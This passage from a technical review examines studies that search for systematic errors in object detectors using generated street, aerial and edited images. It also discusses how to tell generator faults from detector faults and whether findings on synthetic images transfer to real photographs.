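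The table also can't show how many errors are specific to one detector, because the team looked for rows where the detectors disagreed. They take the averages in the last row as a sign that detectors work well on synthetic images. YOLOv5x6's average of 7 per cent supports this, but YOLOv5n's average of 59 per cent hardly does.

### Cars on generated streets

The next tests used outpainted backgrounds, with one drawing of each car and 16 different surroundings. The numbers are wrong answers out of 16.

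| Scene | Angle | Shrunk by | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | Change that removed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple coupe on a foggy street | −80° | 2 | 16 (suitcase) | 4 | 0 | −70° instead of −80° |
| Purple SUV on a foggy beach | 10° | 4.5 | 16 (bus) | 2 | 0 | Shrinking by 2 instead of 4.5 |
| Orange smart car on a lawn in the rain | −30° | 4 | 16 | 16 (truck or bus) | 0 | Black paint |
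| Pink coupe in a city in a thunderstorm | −30° | 5 | 16 | 15 (bus) | 0 | Black paint |

In the most striking case, turning the purple coupe by only ten degrees removed FCOS's error in all 16 pictures. Boreiko and his co-authors conclude that systematic errors occur only under very specific conditions. However, all 16 pictures at each angle share one drawing of the car, so the two sets differ in the drawing as well as the angle.

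The purple SUV gives clearer evidence, because the team shrank the same 16 pictures by different amounts instead of generating new ones. FCOS labelled the SUV a "bus" in all 16 when they were shrunk by a factor of 4.5, but got 13 right when they were shrunk by a factor of 2, so the loss of resolution caused most of the errors.

All four cars have colors that are unusual on real roads, and black paint removed the error for two of them. However, BEV2EGO's results, which cover many more scenes, don't support the conclusion that detectors have trouble with pink, purple and orange cars in general.

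### Ten models on the same two-car scenes

Boreiko and colleagues ran ten models on BEV2EGO's 1,200 two-car scenes. Eight are detectors trained on COCO, including two sizes of RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector. The other two, OneFormer and Mask2Former, are segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to an object or a type of surface. The team used versions of these two trained on Cityscapes, a set of driving images, and drew the tightest possible box around each car the networks marked.

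The results are Mean Median Scores (MMS), for which lower is better.

| Model | mAP on COCO | MMS at IoU 0.50 | MMS over all thresholds | MMS at IoU 0.50, three cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer | – | 0.086 | 0.403 | 0.144 |
| Faster R-CNN, improved | 46.7 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.161 |
| Mask2Former | – | 0.147 | 0.474 | 0.166 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 0.176 | 0.358 | 0.234 |
| RT-DETR-x | 54.0 | 0.179 | 0.355 | 0.234 |
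| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 0.315 | 0.463 | 0.317 |
| YOLOv8x | 52.8 | 0.326 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| YOLOv5x | 49.8 | 0.331 | 0.475 | 0.322 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 0.432 | 0.564 | 0.417 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 0.495 | 0.645 | 0.531 |

The team's main finding is that Faster R-CNN does better than YOLOv5x6 despite its lower COCO score. The COCO scores of YOLOv5x6 and RT-DETR-x differ by a tenth of a point, but RT-DETR-x has little more than half the MMS of YOLOv5x6 at the 0.50 threshold.

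The five YOLO models rank in the same order by COCO score as on the generated scenes. The two orders differ only in how they rank detectors from different families. Across all eight detectors, the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.48, where 1 would mean identical orders. Without Faster R-CNN, it rises to 0.75.

The YOLO models may share a weakness in detecting partly hidden or blurred cars, or they may tend to give lower confidences, which also raises the MMS. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

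OneFormer ranks first at the 0.50 threshold but fourth over all thresholds, and Mask2Former falls from third to seventh. Both networks recognise the cars but produce less precise boxes, perhaps because a few wrongly assigned pixels can stretch a box drawn around a segment. Training on driving images therefore didn't give them a consistent advantage over Faster R-CNN.

### Car types, colours and backgrounds

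Sports cars were the hardest type for eight of the ten models, and smart cars for the other two. Coupes, which look similar to sports cars, were the easiest type for half the models. The difference may come from the particular cars in the source photographs.

Colour made a large difference, but the effect varied by type. The table gives the easiest and hardest colours for four types, averaged over the ten models.

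| Car type | Easiest colour | MMS at IoU 0.50 | Hardest colour | MMS at IoU 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | Red | 0.19 | Brown | 0.27 |
| Sedan | Blue | 0.18 | White | 0.38 |
| Sports car | Red and blue | 0.26 | Black | 0.40 |
| SUV | Blue | 0.18 | Orange | 0.29 |

Purple coupes scored 0.195, the second-best result for any coupe, and pink ones scored 0.196. Black coupes were slightly harder, at 0.24. Black coupes are therefore not easier in general, at least for these ten models, even though the coupe in the SCROD example was mistaken for a bus when it was pink but not when it was black. FCOS and RetinaNet, which made the errors in the SCROD examples, were not among the ten.

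White was the hardest sedan colour for seven of the ten models, even though white sedans are common on real roads. Faster R-CNN scored 0.28 on white sedans and 0.05 on grey ones. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten processed the same pictures, and the white sedans may have been in more difficult positions than the grey ones.

Background had a smaller effect than colour. Averaged over the models, the highway was the hardest background for every type except sedans, which did worst on the beach. The highway may be hard because BEV2EGO puts a level crossroads on it, which makes the scene odd. For sports cars, though, the scores ranged only from 0.29 on a snowy street to 0.32 on the highway. The effect of background is smaller partly because there are six backgrounds and 11 colours, so each average for a background covers more cars and varies less by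 chance.

Nearly every detector had the most difficulty with SUVs seen from the front or rear, although the two segmentation networks made few errors on SUVs. SCROD's errors with the black sports car and the pink smart car also occur at −90 degrees, and those with the purple coupe at −80 degrees. Cars may be harder to detect from these angles because less of their typical outline is visible. The generator has also learned the least about these views, so this pattern needs checking with real photographs or 3D models more than the others do.

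### One car behind another

Some of the errors found with BEV2EGO depend on how much of a car is hidden. In a forest scene, YOLOv5n detected a blue coupe partly hidden by a red sports car with a confidence of 32 per cent. When the team hid slightly more of the coupe, the confidence fell to zero. The much larger YOLOv5x6 still detected the coupe at the same degree of occlusion.

In a different scene, one sports car partly hides another on a snowy street. YOLOv5x6 labelled the hidden car a boat, while RT-DETR-l recognised it with high confidence. Faster R-CNN also detected a boat when a green SUV partly covered a black sports car near a lake, but YOLOv5x6 was right on that scene. YOLOv5x6 and Faster R-CNN therefore make the same kind of mistake on different scenes.

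The lake could easily explain why Faster R-CNN mistook a car for a boat, but the setting doesn't explain the same error on a snowy street, or why an older Faster R-CNN made it with a brown car in a forest. All three are sports cars, so their low, smooth bodies probably matter too.

Small changes removed these errors too. Faster R-CNN recognised the black sports car when the team changed its colour or hid less of it. In four further examples, a single change was enough, either from pink to red paint, from white to grey paint, or from a resolution of 128 pixels to 256 or 512. The resolution changes are the least surprising, since a partly hidden car in a picture 128 pixels wide may cover only a few hundred pixels.

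In scenes with three larger cars in two lanes, seven of the ten models did worse than in scenes with two cars. YOLOv5x and both YOLOv8 models did slightly better, perhaps because the larger cars helped them more than the third car hurt. The models' ranking barely changed. Boreiko and his co-authors report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two tests, but their published scores for the ten models give about 0.98.

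The results for car types were less stable. Sports cars were the hardest type for only five models, and sedans for four. For both RT-DETR models, smart cars went from the second-hardest type to the easiest. A finding such as "RT-DETR has trouble with smart cars" may therefore apply only to the traffic arrangement tested.

### Unusual objects and open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a text prompt describes, whereas a detector trained on COCO is limited to 80 categories. Developers train open-vocabulary detectors on huge collections of images and text, so it is hard to guess what these detectors can't recognise. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) searched for failures by inserting strange objects into photographs of streets.

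For most of their experiments, the researchers used photographs from LostAndFound, a data set of small obstacles on the road, such as toys. They kept the 179 images with exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. They then made 20 versions of each image, using Stable Diffusion to replace the object with something new. The prompt joined up to four random nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and added the word "hybrid". Removing the pictures in which no object had appeared left 3,539.

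Another 4,102 images were made from nuImages, a set of driving photographs. The objects for these images came from a ChatGPT list of things that are unusual on a street, mainly animals and household items, such as a walrus or a sofa.

The team tested four open-vocabulary detectors with five prompts that were kept vague so they would apply to any object. The table gives the share of the 3,539 inserted objects that each detector missed, at a confidence cut-off of 0.1 and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

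| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet | MDETR | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 16% | 25% | 38% | 89% |
| "object . animal . person" | 16% | 20% | 37% | 72% |
| "object on the street" | 26% | 26% | 31% | 49% |
| "obstacle on the street" | 38% | 36% | 40% | 99% |
| "something on the street" | 54% | 82% | 43% | 91% |

Faster R-CNN, which takes no prompt, missed 38 per cent of the objects. YOLO-World missed half of them with the prompt "object on the street" and nearly all of them with "obstacle on the street", although every object on the road is an obstacle. With the second prompt it returned only 68 boxes across all the images, so the word "obstacle" mostly lowered its confidence below the cut-off.

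No wording with "on the street" was reliably better than the others. For Grounding DINO, "object on the street" worked much better than "something on the street" on the altered LostAndFound images, but much worse on the altered nuImages ones. The plain word "object" gave the best precision and recall overall on both sets. Developers can't assume that the best prompt for one set of roads will be the best for another.

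The false alarms are harder to interpret. Grounding DINO returned about ten per image with the prompt "object". But only the inserted object has a label, so a correct box around a parked car, for example, would also count as a false alarm.

### Why the place mattered more than the object

Mütze and her co-authors made four versions of the LostAndFound set, with slightly different generator settings and different random objects, and counted the misses in each of the 179 scenes. The counts per scene had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between versions, so the detectors tended to miss objects in the same scenes each time. If the type of object decided whether a detector found it, the misses would have fallen on different scenes in each version. The correlations with the original photographs, which show real objects, were lower, at 0.44 to 0.61. These are described as Pearson correlations in the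 text and as rank correlations in the table.

This result doesn't explain what makes a scene difficult. Every new object took the place of the original one, so position, approximate size and lighting were also the same in all versions. A scene where the object is small and in shadow would be hard whichever object was used.

To study position separately, the researchers chose several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each. In every copy they inserted one random object at a random place on the road, always in a 100-by-130-pixel box. Four fifths of the places were on the open road and the rest were near its edge. For each pixel in a scene, they then calculated the share of the objects covering it that the detector found, and they drew these shares as a map.

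The maps show clusters of misses. In one scene, Grounding DINO usually found objects at the original place but had great difficulty in the lower right corner and missed more objects than usual in the upper left. In other scenes, it usually missed objects at the original place but found them reliably in other parts of the road. So a scene often seemed difficult because its original object happened to be in a difficult place.

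The clusters remained when the team inserted only robots into a nuImages scene, so differences between kinds of object can't explain them. But they moved when the team changed the scene, the prompt or the detector. YOLO-World performed poorly across most of the road, while Grounding DINO had a few separate blind spots.

The blind spots are in different places in different scenes, so something in the surroundings must contribute to them, such as the road surface, a shadow or a nearby kerb. "Position" in this study therefore stands in for local conditions that the researchers didn't vary separately. The constant box size also complicates the results, because an object 130 pixels high is plausible close to the camera but would be enormous far down the road.

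Mütze and her co-authors also tested whether Grounding DINO just reacts to the edges of an edited area. It marked 175 of 179 plain white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, so it does respond to shapes that obviously don't belong in the scene. But it marked only one of 16 patches of road copied from elsewhere in the picture and none of 21 edited areas that the generator had filled with more road, so an edit alone is usually not enough to make it draw a box.

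### Vehicles seen from above

Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, looked for weaknesses at a much coarser level. They asked in which kinds of landscape a detector has trouble finding vehicles in pictures taken from straight above.

They used Imagen 3, a commercial text-to-image model from Google, because versions of Stable Diffusion often got the perspective or the size of objects wrong in such views. They used the language model GPT-5 to write each prompt from a random choice of scene type, season, weather and vehicles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to record what the finished image actually showed. Where some kinds of image were scarce, they edited existing ones with Imagen 3, for example by changing autumn to summer. They ended up with 5,453 images.

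Images generated from a prompt come without bounding boxes, so two models proposed 53,885 boxes for vehicles, and a person accepted 58.5 per cent of them. This is far quicker than drawing boxes by hand, but it misses any vehicle that both models overlooked. If a detector finds one of those vehicles, the detection is counted as a false positive. Crowded city scenes probably contain the most overlooked vehicles, which could make detectors look worse there than they are.

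The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, each trained separately on three sets of real aerial images, for a total of nine tests. They called a scene type weak if a detector's average precision on it was more than one percentage point below that detector's overall result. Of the nine scene types, urban scenes were weak in all nine tests, industrial scenes in seven and deserts in two. One point is a small margin, but urban scenes are unlikely to have been weak in every test by chance.

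A lack of urban training images explains only part of the detectors' weakness in urban scenes. Two of the training sets, LINZ and UGRC, mostly show rural and residential areas. In the third, DOTAv2, urban scenes are one of the two most common types, yet the detectors trained on it also did poorly on them. Cities may be harder for other reasons, such as closely parked cars, shadows and rooftop equipment.

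For each weak scene type, Panev and colleagues then added about 2,000 real images from Miami, Los Angeles and the outskirts of Phoenix to the training data. Average precision on the generated images rose by 0.9 to 13.4 points. For DOTAv2, they also tested adding the same number of images from LINZ or COCO instead, which lowered the results of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 on most scene types. COCO's photographs are not aerial images, so they are a weak baseline. Random aerial images of American cities and countryside would have been a fairer comparison.

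The study varies season and weather but reports no detection results for either. Weather was also hard to control. Editing made the seasons and scene types more balanced, but it nearly doubled the imbalance between kinds of weather. Imagen 3 sometimes left a sunny picture sunny when prompted for clouds, or moved and repainted the cars while changing the sky.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) fills part of this gap for a different task, finding drones in the sky. It compares synthetic scenes in bad weather with the same scenes in clear conditions, so a drop in performance must come from the weather or its side effects on the image. Every adverse condition lowered the average performance of several YOLO models. Most of the errors were missed drones, and the models rarely reported drones that weren't there.

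### Where the findings agree and where they differ

In the street-level studies, the effect of one attribute depends on the others. White paint is a much bigger problem for sedans than for coupes, and a position on the road can be a blind spot with one prompt but not another.

The studies also suggest that detectors have weak spots for common things, such as white sedans and city streets, as well as for rare combinations, such as a purple coupe in fog. Researchers should be able to confirm or rule out the common weaknesses with real test images, if the colours and scene types are labelled.

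The studies differ most clearly on whether the object itself matters. For SCROD and BEV2EGO, colour and car type could decide the result, while Mütze and colleagues found the object less important than its place. This is partly because the tasks differ. A COCO detector has to label each object as a "car", "boat" or "suitcase", for example, so it can detect an object and still mislabel it. A detector for any "object" can't make that mistake, because it only has to detect that something is there. Mütze and colleagues also infer the object's small role from scenes and places, without comparing the miss rates of, say, dogs and sofas.

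The narrow errors often affect one detector and not another, while the weakness in urban scenes affected all three aerial detectors. This may be because the SCROD team selected errors on which detectors disagreed, whereas the aerial study averaged over all images of a scene type, which smooths out each detector's peculiarities.

### How current the tested detectors are

Most of the detectors in these studies are dated. YOLOv5 appeared in 2020 and YOLOv8 in 2023, and FCOS and the original Faster R-CNN are older than both. *RailSyn* (2026) uses generated images to train detectors of foreign objects on railway tracks. It relies mainly on YOLO11 and DEIM but also includes YOLO12, YOLO13 and YOLO26. Among open-vocabulary detectors, *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) covers YOLOE, based on the newer YOLOv11, and LLMDet, which extends Grounding DINO with a language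 model, but it compares them on aerial images rather than controlled scenes.

Searches with generated images have lagged behind the release of new detectors. Panev and colleagues and Weissl and colleagues used YOLOv8 in 2026. Arif and colleagues tested YOLOv11, but by altering existing driving images. None of the searches described here covers DEIM or YOLO26, so it is unknown whether these detectors still mistake a small sedan on a blue background for an airplane.

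There is some evidence that a recent detector copes well with inserted objects. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to pedestrians and cars that suddenly appear in their path. It used D-FINE-X, a detector trained on COCO and the larger Objects365 collection, to check that the inserted objects were recognisable. D-FINE-X found 99.3 per cent of them in about 51,000 images, with confidence and IoU both at least 0.5.

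This is a much better result than most of those above, but the tests differ in difficulty. *ReactBench-AD* was designed to show objects that are easy to recognise, while Boreiko et al. included hidden cars and images as small as 128 pixels. The figure is also an average, so it could hide a subgroup of about 360 images on which D-FINE-X always fails.

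## How can a generator's mistake be told from a detector's mistake?

When a detector labels a generated car "boat", the detector may be wrong, or the picture may look like a boat. Generating more pictures with different seeds doesn't show which is true, because a generator can make the same mistake on every seed. The tester has to check the pictures, and each way of checking misses some faults.

### Three kinds of faulty image

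Metzen and colleagues distinguish three ways a generated image can be wrong. An out-of-subgroup image shows the right kind of object with the wrong attributes, such as a minivan seen from the side when the prompt specified a rear view. An out-of-class image doesn't show the requested object. An out-of-distribution image is unlike anything a camera would record, for example a car whose bonnet melts into the road.

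If the generator draws a truck instead of the requested minivan and the detector labels it "truck", the tester counts a correct answer as an error. If the image shows the right class but the wrong subgroup, the detector's mistake is real, but the tester files it under the wrong description and may collect the wrong photographs for retraining. Such images can also hide an error. If the generator keeps drawing black coupes when the tester asks for purple ones, the detector can appear to work on purple coupes without having been tested on any.

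A few faulty images per subgroup do little harm if the tester uses the median over seeds, but a subgroup in which most images are out-of-class can produce false errors. Metzen and his co-authors see no reliable way to identify these without a person or another source of correct answers, although adjusting the prompts prevented them in their own tests. In their CLIP check of 100 subgroups of cars, at least 85 per cent of the images in every subgroup matched the request. But these subgroups differed only in colour, background and car type, which are easier to generate correctly than an exact angle.

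In tests of object detectors, a car that outpainting has enlarged is a further fault, since the recorded box no longer fits it.

### What the automatic checks measure

Boreiko and colleagues (2024) used four automatic scores to choose the outpainting model for BEV2EGO. They wanted a model that keeps each car's outline, puts the cars in plausible places and leaves few visible flaws.

The first score, SAM IoU, measures how closely the car's outline after outpainting matches the original. SAM is given a single point at the centre of the old outline and marks the car again, and the program calculates the IoU of the old and new outlines. If outpainting makes a car 20 per cent longer, the IoU falls to 1 / 1.2 = 0.83. The score doesn't depend on what the object is, so a car that turned into a boat of the same shape would still score 1. It can also be too low for an intact car, because SAM may mark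 only a door if the point falls on one.

The second score, TIFA, is the share of questions about the picture that a vision-language model answers as expected. The nine questions for two-car scenes cover the type and colour of each car, whether there is an asphalt road, what kind of path the picture shows, and whether the cars are driving. None covers a car's angle, size or position, or whether the generator added a third car.

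Some of the questions are also flawed. The expected answer to six of the nine is "yes", so a model that always output "yes" would score at least 67 per cent. The question about the path lists "snow" and "sand" as wrong answers, which could penalise an accurate picture of a snow-covered street. If both cars are sedans of different colours, "what color is the sedan?" has two right answers. These flaws matter less for comparing methods on the same scenes than for judging a single picture.

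The other two scores compare the pixels inside the car's outline before and after outpainting. The simpler one is the l₂ norm of the difference:

l₂ = √ Σ (a_p − b_p)²

Here a_p and b_p are the values of pixel p before and after. If a car covers 10,000 pixels and brightness runs from 0 to 1, darkening the whole car by 0.05, as an evening scene might, gives an l₂ of 5. Changing 100 pixels by 0.5, enough to replace a headlight, also gives 5. The multi-scale structural similarity index (MS-SSIM) compares patterns of light and dark at several resolutions, so uniform darkening affects it less. Both scores exclude everything outside the car's original outline, so a model that extends the car can still get a perfect score.

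All three pixel-based scores compare the car after outpainting with the car before it. If Zero123-XL drew a strange front, a good outpainting model preserves it and still scores well.

### Four outpainting methods compared

Boreiko and his co-authors tested four methods on 120 scenes with two cars each, generating nine images per scene. They published the scores as charts and described the results in words.

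The plain inpainting model scored lower on SAM IoU because it enlarged the cars. ControlNet alone followed the road mask but altered the cars, and in some published examples it changed their colour. TIFA's colour questions can detect a colour change, but SAM IoU can't. Inpainting and LoRA, which had no road mask, also scored lower on TIFA. ControlNet combined with the inpainting model had the best SAM IoU and TIFA scores and preserved the pixels about as well as inpainting alone, so BEV2EGO uses it.

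These scores are averages, so a method can score best overall and still get particular scenes wrong. A tester could apply the same scores to every picture on which a detector fails and discard those with, say, a SAM IoU below 0.9. But the checking models also have weaknesses. If SAM also has trouble with a dark, half-hidden car, the filter removes the difficult pictures that the tester was looking for. For a similar reason, Panev and colleagues decided against labelling their aerial images with existing detectors, which may have inherited biases from their training data.

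Panev and his co-authors kept and relabelled images with the wrong attributes. A program matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's description of each image to the closest values on their list. If nothing was close enough, the description became a new value. Relabelling works for broad categories such as "urban" or "winter". It would help less with SCROD, where the tester needs to know whether a car stands at −80 or −70 degrees.

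### Comparing several detectors on the same pictures

Boreiko and colleagues (2023) ruled out the generator as the cause of errors specific to one detector because other detectors recognised the same cars. Metzen and colleagues made the same argument about the orange minivans, which ConvNeXt-B rarely mistook for snowplows.

This is good evidence against out-of-class images but weak evidence against the other two faults. A detector that finds a "car" would probably do so whether the coupe came out purple, as requested, or blue.

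The argument does not help with SCROD's black sports car at −90 degrees on a blue background. The five detectors recognised it in only 2, 4, 6, 10 and 17 per cent of the pictures. Even if no two of them succeeded on the same picture, these shares add up to 39 per cent, so all five failed on at least 61 per cent of the pictures.

Whether such a joint failure points to the generator depends on how often the detectors fail together on good pictures. At their average error rates, five independent detectors would all fail on about 0.06 per cent of pictures:

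0.59 × 0.30 × 0.17 × 0.27 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0006

If the generator also spoiled 1 per cent of its pictures so badly that no detector could succeed, about 95 per cent of the joint failures would come from spoiled pictures. But the detectors are not independent, because they were all trained on COCO and the three torchvision models are all built on ResNet-50. If they failed together on 3 per cent of good pictures, spoiled pictures would account for only a quarter of the joint failures. A joint failure is a reason to inspect the picture, but it does not prove that the picture is faulty.

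The detectors gave the black sports car different wrong labels, including kite and giraffe. They would probably have agreed on a label if the pictures had clearly shown some other object. Their disagreement fits a dark shape with little detail, which could come from a poor drawing or from shrinking the picture too much. The published rates pool all the shrinking factors, so YOLOv5x6's 17 per cent may come mostly from the larger pictures. If so, Zero-1-to-3 did draw a recognisable car, and the loss of resolution caused many of the failures.

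A tester could check whether the generator or the detector was at fault by starting from a different photograph. SCROD normally begins with a side view, but Boreiko and his co-authors note that any view would do. If the tester started with a photograph of the front of a black sports car, Zero-1-to-3 would not have to invent the front. If the detectors recognised this car on the same background and at the same size, the earlier generated image was probably at fault. If they still failed, they probably have trouble with that view.

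An error that only one detector makes can also come from the generator, even when the picture clearly shows a car. Generated pictures may have unnaturally smooth surfaces or faint patterns left by the upscaler, and detectors may differ in their sensitivity to these artefacts. A pattern might cause FCOS to label the car a suitcase without affecting Faster R-CNN, and FCOS might recognise the same car in a photograph.

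In the BEV2EGO results, OneFormer and Mask2Former have low Mean Median Scores, which Boreiko and his co-authors take as a sign that models trained on real driving scenes respond well to the synthetic images. This suggests that most of the cars are recognisable, but it doesn't show how much of YOLOv5n's poor score is due to artefacts.

Changing one attribute at a time gives some evidence of whether the generator or the detector made the mistake. FCOS failed on the purple coupe at −80 degrees but not at −70, so an artefact present in all the pictures can't explain the failure on its own, though one that occurs only at −80 degrees could. Repeating the test with another generator or a 3D model would be more convincing, since these would leave different artefacts.

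### Checking pictures by eye

A person can judge things that the automatic scores leave out, such as whether a car has a plausible front. When a picture has been shrunk, it helps to have a person check the full-size version to see whether the generator drew the right car, and then the shrunken version to see whether the car is still recognisable. If a person can't recognise it, the detector's failure may be unavoidable.

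Inspecting only the detector's failures for faulty pictures distorts the error rate. For example, a detector might fail on eight of 16 pictures, with four faulty pictures among the failures and four among the successes. Removing only the faulty failures leaves four failures in 12 pictures, or 33 per cent. Removing the faulty successes as well leaves four in eight, or 50 per cent. The person inspecting the pictures should therefore see both failures and successes, without knowing which are which. Several people should judge each picture, because opinions differ, as they did about HyNeA's images.

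Panev and colleagues cite about one second for a person to approve or reject a proposed vehicle box and 26 seconds to draw one by hand. At these speeds, checking all 53,885 proposals would take about 15 hours, and drawing the 31,519 approved boxes would take about 228 hours.

The person rejected 41.5 per cent of the boxes proposed on generated images. The team used the same procedure on real aerial photographs and rejected 35 per cent of the boxes in Miami, 52 per cent in Los Angeles and 31 per cent near Phoenix, so most of the rejections on generated images are probably due to mistakes by the models that proposed the boxes, rather than to vehicles that Imagen 3 drew badly.

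### ReactBench-AD's test of inserted objects

The same problem arises in *ReactBench-AD*, where complete driving models often failed to brake for pedestrians and cars inserted in their path. The driving models might have ignored these objects because they looked artificial. The objects were rendered from 3D models into real camera images rather than generated by a diffusion model, but they were still not fully photorealistic.

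In their check, the researchers ran the detector D-FINE-X on both the edited and the original front-camera image. They counted an object as found only if the detector returned a matching box of the right class in the edited image and no such box in the original, so that a real pedestrian in the same place wouldn't count as a success. They calculated the true box from the pixels that had changed strongly, leaving out the object's shadow. They excluded 158 of the 51,276 images because the object wasn't visible in the front camera.

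The overall detection rate was 99.3 per cent, and the lowest was 95.7 per cent, for standing pedestrians at the longest distance setting in one of the two data sets. Most of the missed objects were only partly in view or poorly lit.

This rules out generally unrecognisable objects as the explanation, but a driving model might still react to artefacts that don't affect D-FINE-X. A further test used no inserted objects. It took 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the recorded speed of the tested car, so that it would hit the vehicle within a set time. Three driving models produced no safe plans when the collision was one second away or less. With two seconds left, 23 to 29 per cent of their plans were safe. Artefacts can't have caused these failures, because the images were real.

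The researchers also checked 100 random views for a rendering fault in which an inserted object covers something that should be in front of it, or is covered by something that should be behind it. They found none. If 3 per cent of all views had the fault, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the true share is probably below 3 per cent.

D-FINE-X works as a check here because the benchmark tests driving models. In a test of object detectors, keeping only the pictures in which another detector finds the car would hide every weakness the two detectors share.

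### Metamorphic testing: comparing two related images

Metamorphic testing is a method from software engineering for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two results. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, applied it to object detectors by inserting an extra object into a photograph. If the new object doesn't cover any of the others, the detector should still find all of them:

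mAP( d(i), d(i′) without the inserted object ) = 100%

Here d(i) is the detector's output for the original photograph and d(i′) its output for the edited one. Wang and Su use the first output as the correct answer for the second, so the photographs need no labels. They leave the inserted object out of the comparison because unnatural edges could affect its detection. Missing a badly pasted bird therefore doesn't count as an error, but no longer detecting the elephant next to it does.

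Wang and Su's tool, MetaOD, cuts objects out of other photographs and resizes them to match similar objects in the scene. They tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four publicly available detectors. The detection of other objects changed in 38,345 of the 292,206 edited images (13 per cent). Wang and Su inspected about 800 of these and found only missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes.

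MetaOD chooses positions where an inserted object is likely to cause errors, so its 13 per cent is not a failure rate for ordinary photographs. In a preliminary test, placing a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for the same number of random positions. MetaOD also reports an error when the detector's output has barely changed, for example when its confidence in a distant car falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the cut-off is 0.50.

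Even if the inserted object is not scored, poor editing could still affect the results, because an unnatural edge could disturb the detection of a neighbouring object. Suppose a detector misses an elephant after a bird is inserted near it. A tester could paste a piece of the photograph's own background where the bird was. If the detector still misses the elephant, the cause is probably the edit itself rather than the bird.

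Comparing pairs of images also helps in SCROD's tests. The same purple SUV was shrunk a lot in some pictures and slightly in others, so a mistake by Zero-1-to-3 or the outpainting model can't by itself explain why FCOS failed mostly when the SUV was smaller. Comparisons between car colours are less conclusive, because ControlNet generates a new car when the colour changes, and that car may differ in other ways.

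A metamorphic test checks whether a detector's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. It reports a failure if the detector misses a pedestrian in the original photograph but finds the same pedestrian after the edit, even though the second answer is better. It also passes a detector that labels a coupe "suitcase" in both pictures.

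## Do errors found in generated images occur in real ones?

A generated image can pass every check and still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a detector. Researchers call this the sim-to-real gap, but they often use the term for a different problem. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for the loss of performance when a detector trained on synthetic images is used on real ones. In SCROD and BEV2EGO, the detectors were trained on photographs, and only the test images are synthetic.

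The results of such tests could transfer to real images in several senses. The detector that does best on generated images could also do best on real ones. An attribute, such as occlusion, could have the same effect in both. Or a particular error could recur, so that FCOS would also label a real purple coupe at −80 degrees as a suitcase.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose detector A misses 10 per cent of generated cars and 5 per cent of real ones, while detector B misses 30 and 15 per cent. A does better on both kinds of image, but B may mostly miss black sports cars in the generated images and white vans in the real ones. Retraining B on photographs of black sports cars would fix few of its errors on real images.

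### Ranking models in bad weather

Most of the evidence is about ranking, and much of it comes from segmentation networks. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 segmentation networks trained on the Cityscapes driving images. They trained a ControlNet to generate street images from Cityscapes' pixel labels, then added a phrase such as "in snow" to each prompt. They compared each network's mean IoU on the generated images with its mean IoU on real photographs of bad weather and of Indian roads.

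The table gives the correlation between the real and synthetic scores for two versions of Stable Diffusion. A value of 1 would mean that a linear formula could calculate the real scores exactly from the synthetic ones.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL, a larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 |

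These correlations are high, but ordinary test images can also predict which network performs best in bad weather. For fog, the networks' scores on unaltered Cityscapes photographs correlated at 0.78 with their scores on real foggy images, so the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 added nothing. For night, the generated pictures predicted real scores more than twice as well as the unaltered photographs did. Generated images therefore seem most useful for ranking models in conditions far from the training data.

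The correlations were lower when Loiseau and his co-authors calculated them for each type of object. Depending on the condition, they ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for cars and from 0.52 to 0.86 for people. The correlation was 0.32 for buses at night and −0.16 for bicycles in India. The team points out that both objects are rare in those conditions. A systematic error usually affects a much narrower group than all the bicycles in India, so these results are a reason not to rely on the overall correlation.

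In a second test, the team inserted unexpected objects, such as elephants and sofas, into Cityscapes photographs and measured how well the networks' uncertainty marked them as unknown. For 656 pictures chosen by hand for their realism, most correlations between these results and results on real unknown objects were around 0.8. The correlations were somewhat weaker for the full set of 23,040 pictures.

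Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a similar comparison using simple image filters instead of a generator. Averaged over 15 filters, the networks' scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on real bad-weather photographs, and the team concludes that the filters are a reliable substitute. However, the correlation varied widely by condition. It was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and 0.27 between a brightness filter and real night scenes. The frost filter predicted performance in real fog much better than the fog filter did, with a correlation of 0.68. Testers therefore can't assume that an artificial condition affects a network in the same way as the real condition it is named after.

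Loiseau and his co-authors report a correlation twice as high, 0.70, for the same kind of fog filter. The two teams may have used different filter strengths, and they tested different sets of networks. A set that includes both very weak and very strong networks usually gives a higher correlation, because almost any test separates the two.

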